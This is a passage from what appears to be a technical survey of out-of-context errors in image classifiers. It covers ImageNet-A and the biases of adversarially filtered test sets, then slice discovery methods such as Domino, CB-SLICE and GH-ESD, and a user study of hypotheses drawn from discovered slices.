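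Later models have surpassed these scores. In 2021, *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, by Li, Li and colleagues, already cited 83.7% for EfficientNet-L2, a large network trained with extra images from outside ImageNet. *ImageNet-Hard*, by Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), measured 71.28% for a version of CLIP. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its own model scores slightly below the one from *Perception Encoder* (2025) and above SigLIP 2. All three beat ViT-22B, the strongest fully supervised network in the comparison.

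In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) ran 962 publicly available models on ImageNet-A and found that 801 scored below 30%. Many models with less than 80% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet scored close to zero. Above 80%, ImageNet-A scores rose quickly, and the number of parameters seemed to matter most.

It is hard to tell how much of the progress on ImageNet-A reflects better handling of unusual surroundings. The test images came from public websites, and Li and colleagues warn that extra training data from the internet may come from similar sources. A model might then do well partly because it has seen the same or very similar photographs.

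### What makes the images hard

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and described several kinds of error. Some clearly involved context, such as networks associating snow with shovels, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. Other errors came from colour, texture or shape. For example, a network mistook a digital clock for a keyboard or calculator. For a series of pictures of a swimming alligator, the predictions included a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

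Li and colleagues tried to measure how much the background matters. Ten volunteers drew a box around the object in each image, and the researchers cropped the image to that box. Cropping normally also enlarges the object, because the crop is scaled up to the network's usual input size. To separate the two effects, they first gave a ResNet-50 smaller inputs, which kept the object at roughly its original size. Its accuracy rose from 0% to 16.94%. When they enlarged the crops to the usual input size, accuracy rose to 25.17%, so the network still got about three quarters of the images wrong. By this measure, about two thirds of the gain came from removing the background and one third from enlarging the object.

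Even the first figure measures more than the effect of context. Cropping removes a misleading beach, but it also removes clutter and other objects that the network could reasonably have identified instead. Any change to the image might also produce some improvement, because the filter kept only images that this kind of network got wrong. That effect is probably small, since the newly trained ResNet-50 still scored only 2.17%.

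Accuracy on ImageNet-A also depends on how the images are framed. Taesiri and colleagues enlarged each image and cropped it around the centre, without using the object's location. This alone raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. They point out that a model could score higher on ImageNet-A by learning to zoom in on the centre, even if it became no better at recognising unusual objects. The same procedure did not help CLIP.

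Many objects remain difficult to classify even after the distracting background is cropped out. Li and colleagues selected 3,286 images whose crops a ResNet-50 still misclassified, then cropped them so that each object filled a typical share of the frame. Two people who had passed a qualifying test classified 79.5% and 76.7% of a 600-image sample correctly. The best network tested scored 49.57% on the full set. Its errors must have causes besides the background, such as unusual shapes and viewing angles.

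Peychev and colleagues sorted the errors with a program that checks for the least serious explanation first, such as a confusion between two similar animals. It attributes an error to a spurious correlation if the correct class and the predicted class often appear together in other ImageNet pictures. On ImageNet-A, similar classes accounted for up to 47% of a model's errors on living things. Spurious correlations accounted for at most 6.2% of errors on artefacts, compared with up to 15% on ordinary ImageNet. The program could explain only about half of all errors, even for the best models.

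The 6.2% probably understates the role of context. If a network labeled a photo of a fox in the snow "shovel", the program would miss the connection between snow and shovels, because foxes and shovels rarely appear together and snow is not an ImageNet class. The figure also leaves out objects that a model misses because their usual surroundings are absent, which are the hard positives in NOOCh.

A comparison with human judgement on ordinary ImageNet also shows that the automatic figure is too uncertain to treat as the share of errors caused by context. For *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), a panel of experts sorted 378 of a strong network's errors by hand. They attributed 52 to spurious correlations, and the program put only 7 of those 52 in the same category. Across all 378, the program left 62 unexplained and put another 85 in a different category from the panel. Peychev and colleagues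 reviewed those 85 and found the experts' choice clearly better in 32, so the categories are partly a matter of judgement.

*ImageNet-X* (2022) criticises ImageNet-A and similar sets for containing harder examples without revealing why models get them wrong. It instead has people label how ordinary ImageNet pictures vary, for instance in pose, background or lighting. This requires the annotation that adversarial filtration had avoided. Slice discovery, the subject of the next section, tries to group errors by shared features automatically.

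### Mislabelled images among the errors

A filter that keeps the images a model gets wrong also keeps mislabelled images, because a correct answer to a mislabelled image counts as wrong. In an invented example, 1% of a collection of 10,000 images have the wrong label, and the reference model correctly identifies what is shown in 95% of the images.

The model gets 5% of the 9,900 correctly labelled images wrong, or 495. It recognises about 95 of the 100 mislabelled images, but these count as errors because its answers differ from the labels. The other 5 or so also count as errors, unless a wrong answer happens to match the wrong label. The filter therefore keeps about 595 images, of which 100, or 17%, are mislabelled. A perfect model would be marked wrong on those 100 and score only 83% on the selected set.

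If m is the share of wrong labels and e the model's true error rate, the share of labelling mistakes among the selected images is

m / (m + (1 − m) · e)

If m = 1% of images are mislabelled, 5% of the selected images are mislabelled when the reference model is right on 80% of images, and 50% when it is right on 99%. The share rises because a better model makes fewer real errors, while the number of wrong labels in the collection stays the same.

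In real datasets, many of a model's apparent mistakes can turn out not to be clear mistakes. *When does dough become a bagel?* reports an expert review of 676 apparent mistakes by strong models on ordinary ImageNet. In 298 cases (44%), the model's answer was correct, the image was ambiguous, or the original label was wrong or problematic.

ImageNet-A seems to have benefited from being checked by hand. When Li and colleagues' volunteers cropped the images, they removed only 127 of the 7,500. Some of the removed images showed objects from several classes, and one labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance. But the volunteers were drawing boxes and may not have noticed subtler mistakes, such as an insect labelled as the wrong species.

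### Harder for the model that did the selecting

Even with perfect labels, it is unfair to compare a model with others on a set of its own errors. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that networks A and B are each wrong on 1,000 images out of 10,000, and that 400 of these errors are the same. On the images that A gets wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 60%. If researchers instead select the images that B gets wrong, the scores are reversed. A third network, similar to A and sharing 800 of its errors, would score only 20% on the images that A gets wrong, although all three networks are equally accurate on the whole collection.

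Taesiri and colleagues built their challenge set, ImageNet-Hard, from images in seven existing ImageNet-style sources, using CLIP as the reference model. They kept an image only if CLIP got all 324 zoomed and shifted versions of it wrong. This table compares accuracy on three test sets.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A (selected with ResNet-50) | ImageNet-Hard (selected with CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
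| AlexNet | 56.16% | 1.75% | 7.34% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75% | 0.21% | 14.74% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.75% | 9.64% | 18.52% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.03% | 71.28% | 1.86% |

On both challenge sets, the kind of model used to select the images scores lowest, even below AlexNet, which is almost 20 percentage points worse on ordinary ImageNet. A higher-resolution version of the same CLIP model scored 2.02% on ImageNet-Hard, while a separately trained model of the same design, from the OpenCLIP family, scored 15.60%. Selection doesn't explain every difference in the table, since AlexNet scored far below CLIP on ImageNet-A although neither model was used to select its images.

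*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied this effect in language tasks using AFLite, a filtering method from *WinoGrande* (2019). AFLite trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, using a model's embeddings of the examples as input. Each example gets a predictability score, which is the share of these classifiers that answer it correctly. If 45 out of 50 are right, the score is 0.9. AFLite removes examples whose score reaches a threshold, and repeats the process until few are left to remove.

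AFLite is based on the idea that a simple classifier often succeeds by using a superficial cue, so the examples it classifies easily are likely to contain one. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that AFLite can remove examples with spurious cues that nobody had identified beforehand. AFLite removes the easiest examples, so it filters less strictly than the method behind ImageNet-A, which keeps only the hardest.

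Phang and colleagues filtered four test sets with each of 18 language models, then evaluated all 18 on every filtered set. Stronger filtering models generally produced harder sets. On MNLI, a natural language inference test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%. The scores were so close together that a few examples could change the ranking.

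The ranking of the models also depended on which one had done the filtering. A model usually fell several places, and never rose, when its own pretrained version was the filter. Stronger filters also left examples on which the five human annotators had agreed less. Low agreement can mean that the label is wrong or that the sentence has more than one reasonable reading.

Selection can also be biased in favour of the reference model. If researchers treat every disagreement between the model and a label as a suspected labelling mistake and discard the image without checking, they remove the model's real errors and raise its score. NOOCh is less exposed to either bias because it uses a model's losses only to choose tasks and uses annotations to identify the hard images.

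### Several models, new labels and fresh images

Supporters of adversarial filtration can argue that these biases are manageable. ImageNet-A was hard for many networks besides ResNet-50, so the networks do share some weaknesses. Phang and colleagues suggest combining a diverse set of reference models, which would make the result depend less on any one of them. They also recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the reference model to judge the set's difficulty.

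However, using several models can make the labelling problem worse. In the earlier example, suppose that researchers keep only images that two models both get wrong, and that the models share half of their 495 real errors. About 250 real errors remain, but both models are still marked wrong on nearly all of the 100 mislabelled images. The share of selected images that are mislabelled rises from 17% to almost 30%. Phang and colleagues also note that an ensemble would not solve low agreement between annotators.

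Using several models therefore has to be combined with relabelling. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) describes a set selected with an object detector, with human annotators to ensure the quality of the labels. For ImageNet-Hard, Taesiri and colleagues flagged 3,133 doubtful images, asked 41 students to check them, and removed 2,280. They estimate that 14.7% of the final 10,980 images still have labelling problems. If the experts' answers differ because an image is ambiguous, recording the range of answers may be better than forcing a single label.

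Researchers can use the selected errors to form a guess, for example that snow makes a network answer "shovel", and then test it on new pictures collected without running the network first. They would need pictures of snow with and without shovels, and of similar scenes without snow. Because no model chose these pictures, the results would not be biased against the reference model, and they would give an error rate for each kind of scene. If the network wrongly answers "shovel" no more often in snow than elsewhere, the guess was probably wrong.

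## Domino: grouping errors and describing what they share

The ImageNet-A filter collects a model's errors without sorting them, so researchers have to look through the pictures and guess what the errors have in common. Slice discovery automates the sorting. It searches for coherent slices, or groups of examples that share a characteristic (such as cows on pavement), on which a model does worse than elsewhere. A slice discovery method outputs candidates for the OOC criterion φ, which a person chooses in Madras and Zemel's framework.

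*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the task with models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube visible on the X-ray, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. It then tends to miss collapsed lungs without a drain (hard positives) and to raise false alarms on X-rays that show a drain but no collapse (hard negatives). The misses are especially dangerous because a patient without a drain may not have been treated yet. If the hospital's data do not record who had a drain, researchers cannot simply sort the X-rays into those with and without one and compare the error rates.

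### The slice discovery problem

Let X be an input, Y its correct answer and h a trained classifier. A yes-or-no variable S records whether an example belongs to a particular slice, for instance collapsed lungs without a drain. The classifier underperforms on S if

E[ m(h(X), Y) | S = 1 ] < E[ m(h(X), Y) | S = 0 ] − ε

where m is a measure of performance such as accuracy and ε is a margin. If ε is 10 percentage points and the classifier is right on 90% of the other X-rays, it must be right on fewer than 80% of those in the slice.

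There may be several such slices, S₁ to Sₖ, and they may overlap. The method receives h and a set of labelled examples, but not the values of S. It has to return slicing functions ψ, each a rule that decides from an input and its correct answer whether the example belongs to a group. The output is a success if, for every true slice Sᵤ, at least one of the returned rules ψᵥ satisfies

P( Sᵤ = 1 | ψᵥ(X, Y) = 1 ) > β

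With β = 0.8, more than 80% of the X-rays that the rule selects must show a collapsed lung without a drain. The definition includes the assumption that every true slice corresponds to a concept an expert would recognise, so a rule that mostly selects members of one slice is also coherent.

The criterion requires precision but not completeness. A rule passes if the 10 X-rays it selects all show a collapsed lung without a drain, even if the dataset contains 500 such X-rays. Ten good examples may be enough to suggest a hypothesis, but not to show how common the problem is. The rules also use the correct diagnosis for each X-ray, so they cannot flag risky cases among new X-rays that no doctor has read.

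According to *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), most methods embed the inputs, sometimes reduce the number of dimensions, cluster the embeddings and rank the clusters by the model's performance. They usually use the classifier's internal representation as the embedding. The paper also notes that researchers had not yet widely applied these methods to medical images.

### How Domino forms the groups

For photographs, Domino uses CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP is likely to represent X-rays poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained similar joint embeddings on chest X-rays and radiologists' reports. They did the same with 6,254 EEG recordings (electrical brain activity) and neurologists' reports. The approach depends on the reports mentioning the features that matter, such as chest drains.

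Domino then fits an error-aware mixture model, which treats the data as a mixture of groups. Each group j has a share πⱼ of the examples, a typical region of the embedding space, a distribution pⱼ of correct answers and a distribution qⱼ of predictions. The region is a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) with mean μⱼ and spread Vⱼ. If zᵢ is the embedding of example i, yᵢ its correct answer and ŷᵢ the classifier's prediction, the fitting procedure looks for the groups that maximise

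Σᵢ log Σⱼ πⱼ · N(zᵢ; μⱼ, Vⱼ) · pⱼ(yᵢ)^γ · qⱼ(ŷᵢ)^γ

It does so by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating how strongly each example belongs to each group and refitting the groups to those estimates.

The exponent γ sets the balance between coherence and error. With γ = 0, the labels and predictions have no effect, and Domino clusters the images only by their embeddings. A large γ favours groups whose members share a type of error, even if they look less alike.

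For example (with invented numbers), suppose a bird detector mistakes an empty sky for a bird, and the picture could belong to either of two equally common groups. Group A is mostly false alarms, where 95% of the pictures have no bird and the detector predicts "bird" on 90%. Group B is mostly correctly recognised birds in flight, where only 5% of the pictures have no bird and the detector predicts "bird" on 95%. The picture's embedding is 100 times as likely under B as under A. With γ = 1, the products are 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 for A and 100 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75 for B, so the picture belongs to B with a weight of 85%. With γ = 10, the label and prediction terms are raised to the tenth power. A then gets 0.855¹⁰, or about 0.2, and B gets 100 × 0.0475¹⁰, or about 6 trillionths, so the picture belongs almost entirely to A.

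Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10. They advise users to lower it if the groups look incoherent and to raise it if the classifier does not underperform on them. A simpler approach is to append each example's loss to its embedding and cluster as usual, but they found that this often fails, probably because the other dimensions outweigh the one that holds the loss.

The model starts each group from a single cell of the confusion matrix, the table that counts every combination of correct answer and prediction. It fits 25 groups and keeps those with the largest difference between answers and predictions, Σ |qⱼ(c) − pⱼ(c)| over all classes c. Group A in the example scores 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.7, while B scores 0. A group with as many false alarms as misses would also score 0 despite its errors, but starting from single cells makes such groups less likely.

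### From a group of errors to the word "sky"

Domino describes each group by comparing it with a long list of phrases. Eyuboglu and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which birds and skies usually occur together, so a bird detector raises false alarms on skies without birds. The table shows the calculation for such a case, using invented numbers and embeddings with only three dimensions, which stand for sky, bird and outdoors. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, few of which have such a clear meaning.

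| Picture without a bird | Prediction | Sky | Bird | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clouds over the sea | bird | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| clear sky at noon | bird | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| plane above a field | bird | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| narrow street | no bird | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| forest path | no bird | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| kitchen | no bird | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean of the three errors | | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
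| Mean of all six pictures | | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Difference | | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The three false alarms have similar embeddings, the same correct answer and the same prediction, so the mixture model puts them in one group. Domino averages their embeddings and subtracts the average of the group's most common class, here "no bird". It then returns the phrase whose embedding t gives the largest dot product

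t · (z̄_group − z̄_class)

If the phrases "sky", "bird" and "outdoors" each point along their own dimension, they score 0.3, 0 and 0.1, so Domino returns "sky". Without the subtraction, "outdoors" would have scored highest, by 0.7 to 0.6, although it also describes most of the pictures the detector got right.

A person still has to combine the word "sky" with the answers and predictions to get the hypothesis "the detector reports birds in empty skies". The word also describes only what the pictures have in common, which may not have caused the errors. To find out whether it did, someone has to test the detector on new pictures, as with snow and shovels.

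Domino can only return phrases from its list. For ImageNet, the list was the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia, each placed after "a photo of", so a two-word answer like "bird feeder" was impossible. For portraits, a language model filled in thirty templates, such as "a photo of a person" followed by two blanks. The medical lists came from physicians' reports, with 159,830 texts for chest X-rays and 41,258 for EEG.

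### Testing Domino on planted slices

Nobody has a complete list of the slices on which a real model fails, so Eyuboglu and colleagues built test settings in which the failing slice was known. They took datasets with detailed annotations, changed the training data so that a model would probably fail on a chosen slice, and trained a model. They kept the combination of data, model and slice if the model's accuracy on the slice was at least 10 percentage points lower than elsewhere. They then tested whether Domino and competing methods could find the slice without the annotations that defined it.

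| Kind of slice | How it arises | Natural images | Chest X-rays | EEG | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | a subclass makes up 1% to 10% of its class | 177 | 15 | 10 | 202 |
| Correlation | the answer and another attribute usually agree, but not in the slice | 520 | 176 | 10 | 706 |
| Noisy label | 1% to 30% of the labels in a subclass are wrong | 287 | 30 | 10 | 327 |
| Total | | 984 | 221 | 30 | 1,235 |

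Correlation slices, such as the chest-drain problem, are the closest match to out-of-context examples. In noisy-label slices, the model fails because it learned from wrong labels, whereas the mislabelled images in a filtered test set only make it appear to fail.

The score is precision-at-10, the share of a group's ten strongest members that belong to the planted slice. Only the best group that a method returns counts, and the scoring program uses the hidden annotations to pick it. A user without those annotations would have to go through all the groups and decide which were worth pursuing.

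Domino found 36% of the 1,235 planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, but still missed almost two thirds. Eyuboglu and colleagues scored the descriptions only on natural images, and report that Domino named the slice exactly in 35% of settings. Domino ranked the correct name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases for 41.0% of correlation slices, 39.0% of noisy-label slices and 34.7% of rare slices. The correct name or a synonym was in the top ten for 55.4%, 48.7% and 57.4%, respectively.

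Simply splitting the data into the cells of the confusion matrix worked better than Domino's mixture model on correlation slices in natural images. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 800 of 1,000 collapsed lungs have a drain, and that the model misses 5% of these but 50% of the 200 without one. That makes 40 misses with a drain and 100 without, so 71% of all misses belong to the slice of collapsed lungs without a drain. When the correlation is strong, the misses are nearly the group one is looking for, and the remaining difficulty is to see what the X-rays have in common.

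The mixture model was much more useful for rare and noisy-label slices. A rare breed of dog may account for only a few of the errors in its cell, so the cell alone would not reveal it. On natural images, the mixture model's mean precision-at-10 was 0.639, about twice that of the next-best method, GEORGE, with the same embeddings.

The benefit of training the embedding with text also varies. For natural images and trained models, CLIP did no better than BiT, which is trained on images alone, though both beat the classifier's own representation by nearly 15 points. Their lead over the classifier's representation was much smaller for correlation slices, probably because a classifier that relies on an attribute also represents it. In these settings, CLIP's main advantage over BiT is that it makes the descriptions possible.

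### What planted slices can and cannot show

With a planted slice, researchers can check a method's output against a known answer and change one condition at a time. Eyuboglu and colleagues found, for example, that slices are harder to discover when they are rare or when the planted correlation is weak. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained models with known weaknesses on synthetic images. They found that how well discovery methods work depends on the number of weaknesses and the features that define them, and ran further experiments on COCO photographs to confirm this.

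The score can be unfair to a method, however, because a trained model may also fail on slices that nobody planted, and the method gets no credit for finding those. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore ran a second set of tests with simulated predictions. For natural images, the simulated model was right 40% of the time inside the planted slice and 75% outside it, with the outside errors spread at random, so there was probably only one coherent slice to find. Methods often scored higher on these tests, but real models' errors rarely follow such a tidy pattern.

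Researchers can only plant slices for concepts that somebody has already thought of and labelled, such as blonde hair or a breed of dog. The 36% figure therefore doesn't estimate how many unknown slices Domino would find in a new model. Those slices may be less likely to have a simple name, or to differ in ways that CLIP's training texts describe. The figure also doesn't show what share of the reported groups are real weaknesses, because the scoring ignores every group except the best match.

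Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give users a false sense of security, and say that users should still test on representative data with accurate labels. Even when a tool discovers a group correctly, people still have to understand it, and *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) examines how well they do this.

### CB-SLICE: misread features or rare combinations

Domino's descriptions come from CLIP, not from the classifier, so a phrase can fit a group of errors perfectly and have nothing to do with why the classifier made them. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a concept bottleneck model. A concept encoder first predicts features that people understand, such as "black bill" or "lake". A label predictor then computes the answer from those features alone, so people can read the predictions behind every wrong answer.

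CB-SLICE looks only at the validation pictures that the model got wrong, and takes three steps:

1. Change each predicted concept in turn, measure how much the final answer changes, and keep the most influential concepts for each class.
2. Cluster the errors by the encoder's outputs for these concepts, favouring groups whose members share both the correct and the predicted values.
3. Describe each group by the concepts that would most change its membership if someone altered them.

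The score in step 1 is

T = (1 − ĉ) · D(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉ · D(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ)

where ĉ is the predicted probability that the concept is present, ŷ is the original distribution over answers, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the distributions after setting the concept to absent or present. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. A concept tends to score high if the encoder is unsure about it and the answer depends on it. One that the encoder gets wrong with great confidence may score low, because the formula gives little weight to the value that would change the answer.

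Comparing the concepts in a CB-SLICE description with the correct ones shows whether the encoder or the label predictor caused a failure. Konforti and colleagues show both cases with MNIST-Sum, a task in which a model adds two handwritten digits from 0 to 3. In one group of errors, the encoder classified a 3 on the right as a 2, so the model predicted 5 instead of 6. In another, the encoder classified both digits of a "2, 2" pair correctly, but the label predictor still output 5 instead of 4. The training set had only 25 such pairs, compared with 250 for most others. The first error calls for more varied examples of a handwritten 3, and the second for more pairs of 2s.

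The same distinction applies to out-of-context examples. A model might misclassify an image of a cow on a road because its encoder fails to detect the cow, or because its label predictor has rarely received "cow" and "road" together.

On Waterbirds, CB-SLICE found landbirds on water that the model misclassified as waterbirds. The encoder had also wrongly predicted "medium size" for them, and about 94% of the birds with that annotation are waterbirds. The water background was not enough to cause the error on its own, since the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. A description based on CLIP might return the word "ocean", which would suggest that the background alone caused the error.

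The table compares the two methods on concept bottleneck models whose two stages were trained together. Homogeneity is the share of all examples in a discovered group that belong to the known slice the group matches.

| Dataset | Known slices | Precision-at-10, Domino | Precision-at-10, CB-SLICE | Homogeneity, Domino | Homogeneity, CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | birds on the wrong background | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
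| CelebA | blonde men, women with heavy makeup | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| MetaShift | cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum | "1, 1" pairs that are not red, "2, 2" pairs | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

CB-SLICE leads on every dataset, but the comparison favours it because its concept labels include the attributes that define most of the known slices, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds and the colour red in MNIST-Sum. Group DRO had a similar advantage on NOOCh-CE, where the training groups came from the same annotations as the test.

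The homogeneity figures are especially hard to compare because CB-SLICE groups only errors, while Domino groups all validation pictures. On Waterbirds, an automatic rule for choosing the number of groups gave Domino four groups for 3,696 pictures, an average of 924 per group. Only 155 of the pictures show landbirds on water, so even if a group of average size contained all of them, its homogeneity would be about 17%.

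CB-SLICE also needs a concept bottleneck model, which may fail on different examples from the network someone wants to debug. An ordinary network classified 75.0% of waterbirds on land correctly, and the jointly trained bottleneck model 63.6%. For cats outdoors, the figures were 68.0% and 38.0%. A slice found in the bottleneck model therefore needs a separate test to show whether the ordinary network fails on it too. Konforti and colleagues point out that people can build bottleneck models on top of existing networks, which might narrow this gap. They also acknowledge that incomplete or inaccurate concept labels may make the method less effective.

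### GH-ESD: starting from a written hypothesis

Domino and CB-SLICE form groups first and then describe them. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead starts by generating possible reasons for failure and then tests each one. It is for object detection, where a model draws boxes around objects, and segmentation, where the model outlines them pixel by pixel. In these tasks one picture can contain both correct and incorrect results, so the method examines individual objects and errors instead of whole pictures.

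The hypotheses have two sources. A language model receives a short description of the task and lists situations likely to cause trouble, such as a bicycle at night. A vision-language model describes regions of sample images, and the language model turns recurring features into further hypotheses. In tests, precision-at-10 was 0.62 with hypotheses from general knowledge alone, 0.21 with those from images alone, and 0.73 with both.

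To test a hypothesis, GH-ESD asks a vision-language model whether each region matches the description, and compares the raw scores z for "yes" and "no":

c = e^z(yes) / (e^z(yes) + e^z(no))

If z is 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the match c is 0.88. The method takes the regions with c above 0.5, sorts them by c and slides a window along the list. It fits a straight line to error against c within each window, and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope across the windows exceeds 0.2, because a real weakness should produce more errors as the description fits better. The hypothesis "very distant cars" failed because the errors followed no consistent trend.

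Taking the steepest of many windows is lenient because chance can produce a steep slope in a short stretch of data. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which gave almost the same results (an F1 of 0.78 instead of 0.77). These results held after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

For the evaluation, the team built GESD, a benchmark drawn from more than 12,000 images. Three researchers looked through the errors of four detectors and one segmentation model and defined 21 slices for each task. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these slices. The team replaced every prediction not matched to a slice with the correct answer, so no other errors remain. This makes the scoring clear but removes the miscellaneous errors that make discovery hard in practice.

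GH-ESD reached a precision-at-10 of 0.73 for detection, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which searches combinations of short tags. GH-ESD returned 102 hypotheses, while HiBug2 returned 3,666 tag combinations. A language model judged 74% of the hypotheses and 36% of the tag combinations to be relevant to a known slice. Tags such as "bicycle" and "occluded" do not capture the relation in "bicycle partially occluded by a person".

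For segmentation, the average was 0.805, and the method found at least some members of 20 of the 21 slices. It found none of the remaining slice, surfboards on land, which is a textbook out-of-context case. NOOCh's fixed rule, which selects surfboards with little sea or sky around them, would have found at least some of the pictures that this open-ended search missed.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whole-image classification on NICO++, a collection of photographs in which they paired categories with contexts such as grass, rock or dim lighting. At three strengths of pairing, GH-ESD scored 0.64, 0.66 and 0.69, while Domino scored 0.24, 0.25 and 0.27. However, the task description they gave the language model lists all six contexts, so GH-ESD did not have to discover which contexts might matter. A person with such a list could check the contexts one by one.

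Domino's scores vary widely between papers. Zhang and colleagues list a score of 1.00 on Waterbirds, which they took from earlier work, while Konforti and colleagues measured 0.53 on an ordinary network. The official validation set has balanced backgrounds, but Konforti and colleagues rebuilt it to match the training data, which left only 44 waterbirds on land. If the higher score comes from the balanced set, much of the difference may come from the number of out-of-context pictures in each set. A developer's own validation data would usually resemble the harder, rebuilt set.

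The team also tried to repair a bicycle detector using the slice of bicycles partly hidden by a person. Ordinary fine-tuning raised average precision for bicycles from 27.20 to 28.58, and a version of group DRO that used the slice raised it to 33.59. But the group DRO run also used a learning rate five times as high, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the slice information.

### Active slice discovery: spending a few human labels

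A person who has noticed one strange error may want to find more like it. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-5, which answered that Montreal is further north than London and that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Both answers are wrong, and in both pairs the colder city is further south. The model may be using cold as context for "north". More questions about warm northern cities could test this.

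Active slice discovery extends the formal problem by adding an annotator who can label K examples as inside or outside the slice. The method starts with a few examples that already have slice labels and many that do not. It chooses which examples the annotator labels, and must then return a rule that recognises the slice in new examples. The "least confidence" strategy always chooses the example that the current rule classifies with the least confidence, because labelling a clear case would add little information.

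The researchers tested this on comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, using the internal representations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. For a slice labelled "disagree", a small neural network recognised members with 85.8% accuracy after using 250 of the 12,504 available labels (2%). A support vector machine, a simpler classifier, reached 81.0% with 3,500 labels. It reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels when its input came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits the representation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Choosing which comments to label based on uncertainty worked better than choosing them at random or for variety.

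Some slices were much easier to learn than others. A few hundred labels were enough for comments about identities such as "female" or "christian", which probably share many words. For slices based on readers' reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", accuracy hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 labels in the experiment that compared slices. The 250-label result came from a different classifier that needed careful tuning. It is the best test accuracy of all the configurations tried, so a new user should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

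Accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing the size of the slice. If only 15% of comments belonged to it, always answering "no" would be right 85% of the time. And because people had defined the slices in advance, the experiment measures how efficiently a method can learn to recognise a known category. It does not test whether the toxicity classifier did worse on that category, or whether the method would have helped anyone find a category they had not thought of.

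## Whether people draw correct hypotheses from discovered slices

A slice discovery method returns a group of pictures, and a person then has to describe where the model fails. A developer who concludes that a detector misses stop signs in snow may delay a launch in snowy regions or pay for winter photographs. If the detector works as well in snow as in other conditions, the money is wasted and the real weakness remains. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) measured how often such conclusions are right. Earlier evaluations had mostly tested only whether people could describe a slice, without checking the description against the model's behaviour.

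### The experiment

Johnson and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, on COCO photographs without planting any weaknesses in it. They picked five kinds of object that it detected at least half the time: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took the top four slices from Domino and the top four from PlaneSpot, which groups pictures by the network's internal representation and its confidence. They added four groups of randomly chosen errors as a baseline, to imitate a developer looking through unsorted mistakes.

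The 15 participants were computer science students with intermediate knowledge of machine learning. Each worked through 12 of the 60 groups without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they saw 20 pictures with a red border around the errors, wrote one description that fitted as many pictures as possible, and marked the ones it fitted. Three people saw each group, which gave 180 hypotheses.

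A hypothesis counted as correct if

accuracy(D) − accuracy(Φ) > 0.2

where D is the set of pictures that contain the object and Φ is the part of D that matches the description. Since every picture contains the object, the study can reveal hard positives but not hard negatives.

To estimate the gap, the researchers ranked the pictures by their CLIP similarity to the description, looked through the top 80 and kept the first 40 that matched. They compared the network's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 pictures closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". They left out 44 of the 180 hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 matching pictures for each. Those 44 probably include some of the most unusual settings, which matter most for out-of-context examples.

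Of the remaining 136 hypotheses, 70 (51%) were correct. The table also gives two other estimates of the gap, both of which compare matching pictures with all pictures of the object. One uses the same matching pictures, and the other selects pictures that fit the description better than they fit the object's name alone.

| Source of the 20 pictures | Correct, main method | Correct, compared with all pictures | Correct, alternative retrieval | Average number of pictures the description fitted |
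|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% | 12.9 |

Domino leads in every column. With the main method, its advantage over random errors was statistically significant at every threshold from 10 to 40 percentage points, while PlaneSpot's advantage was mostly not significant. The tests treat the hypotheses as independent, although each person wrote 12 and each group produced three, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

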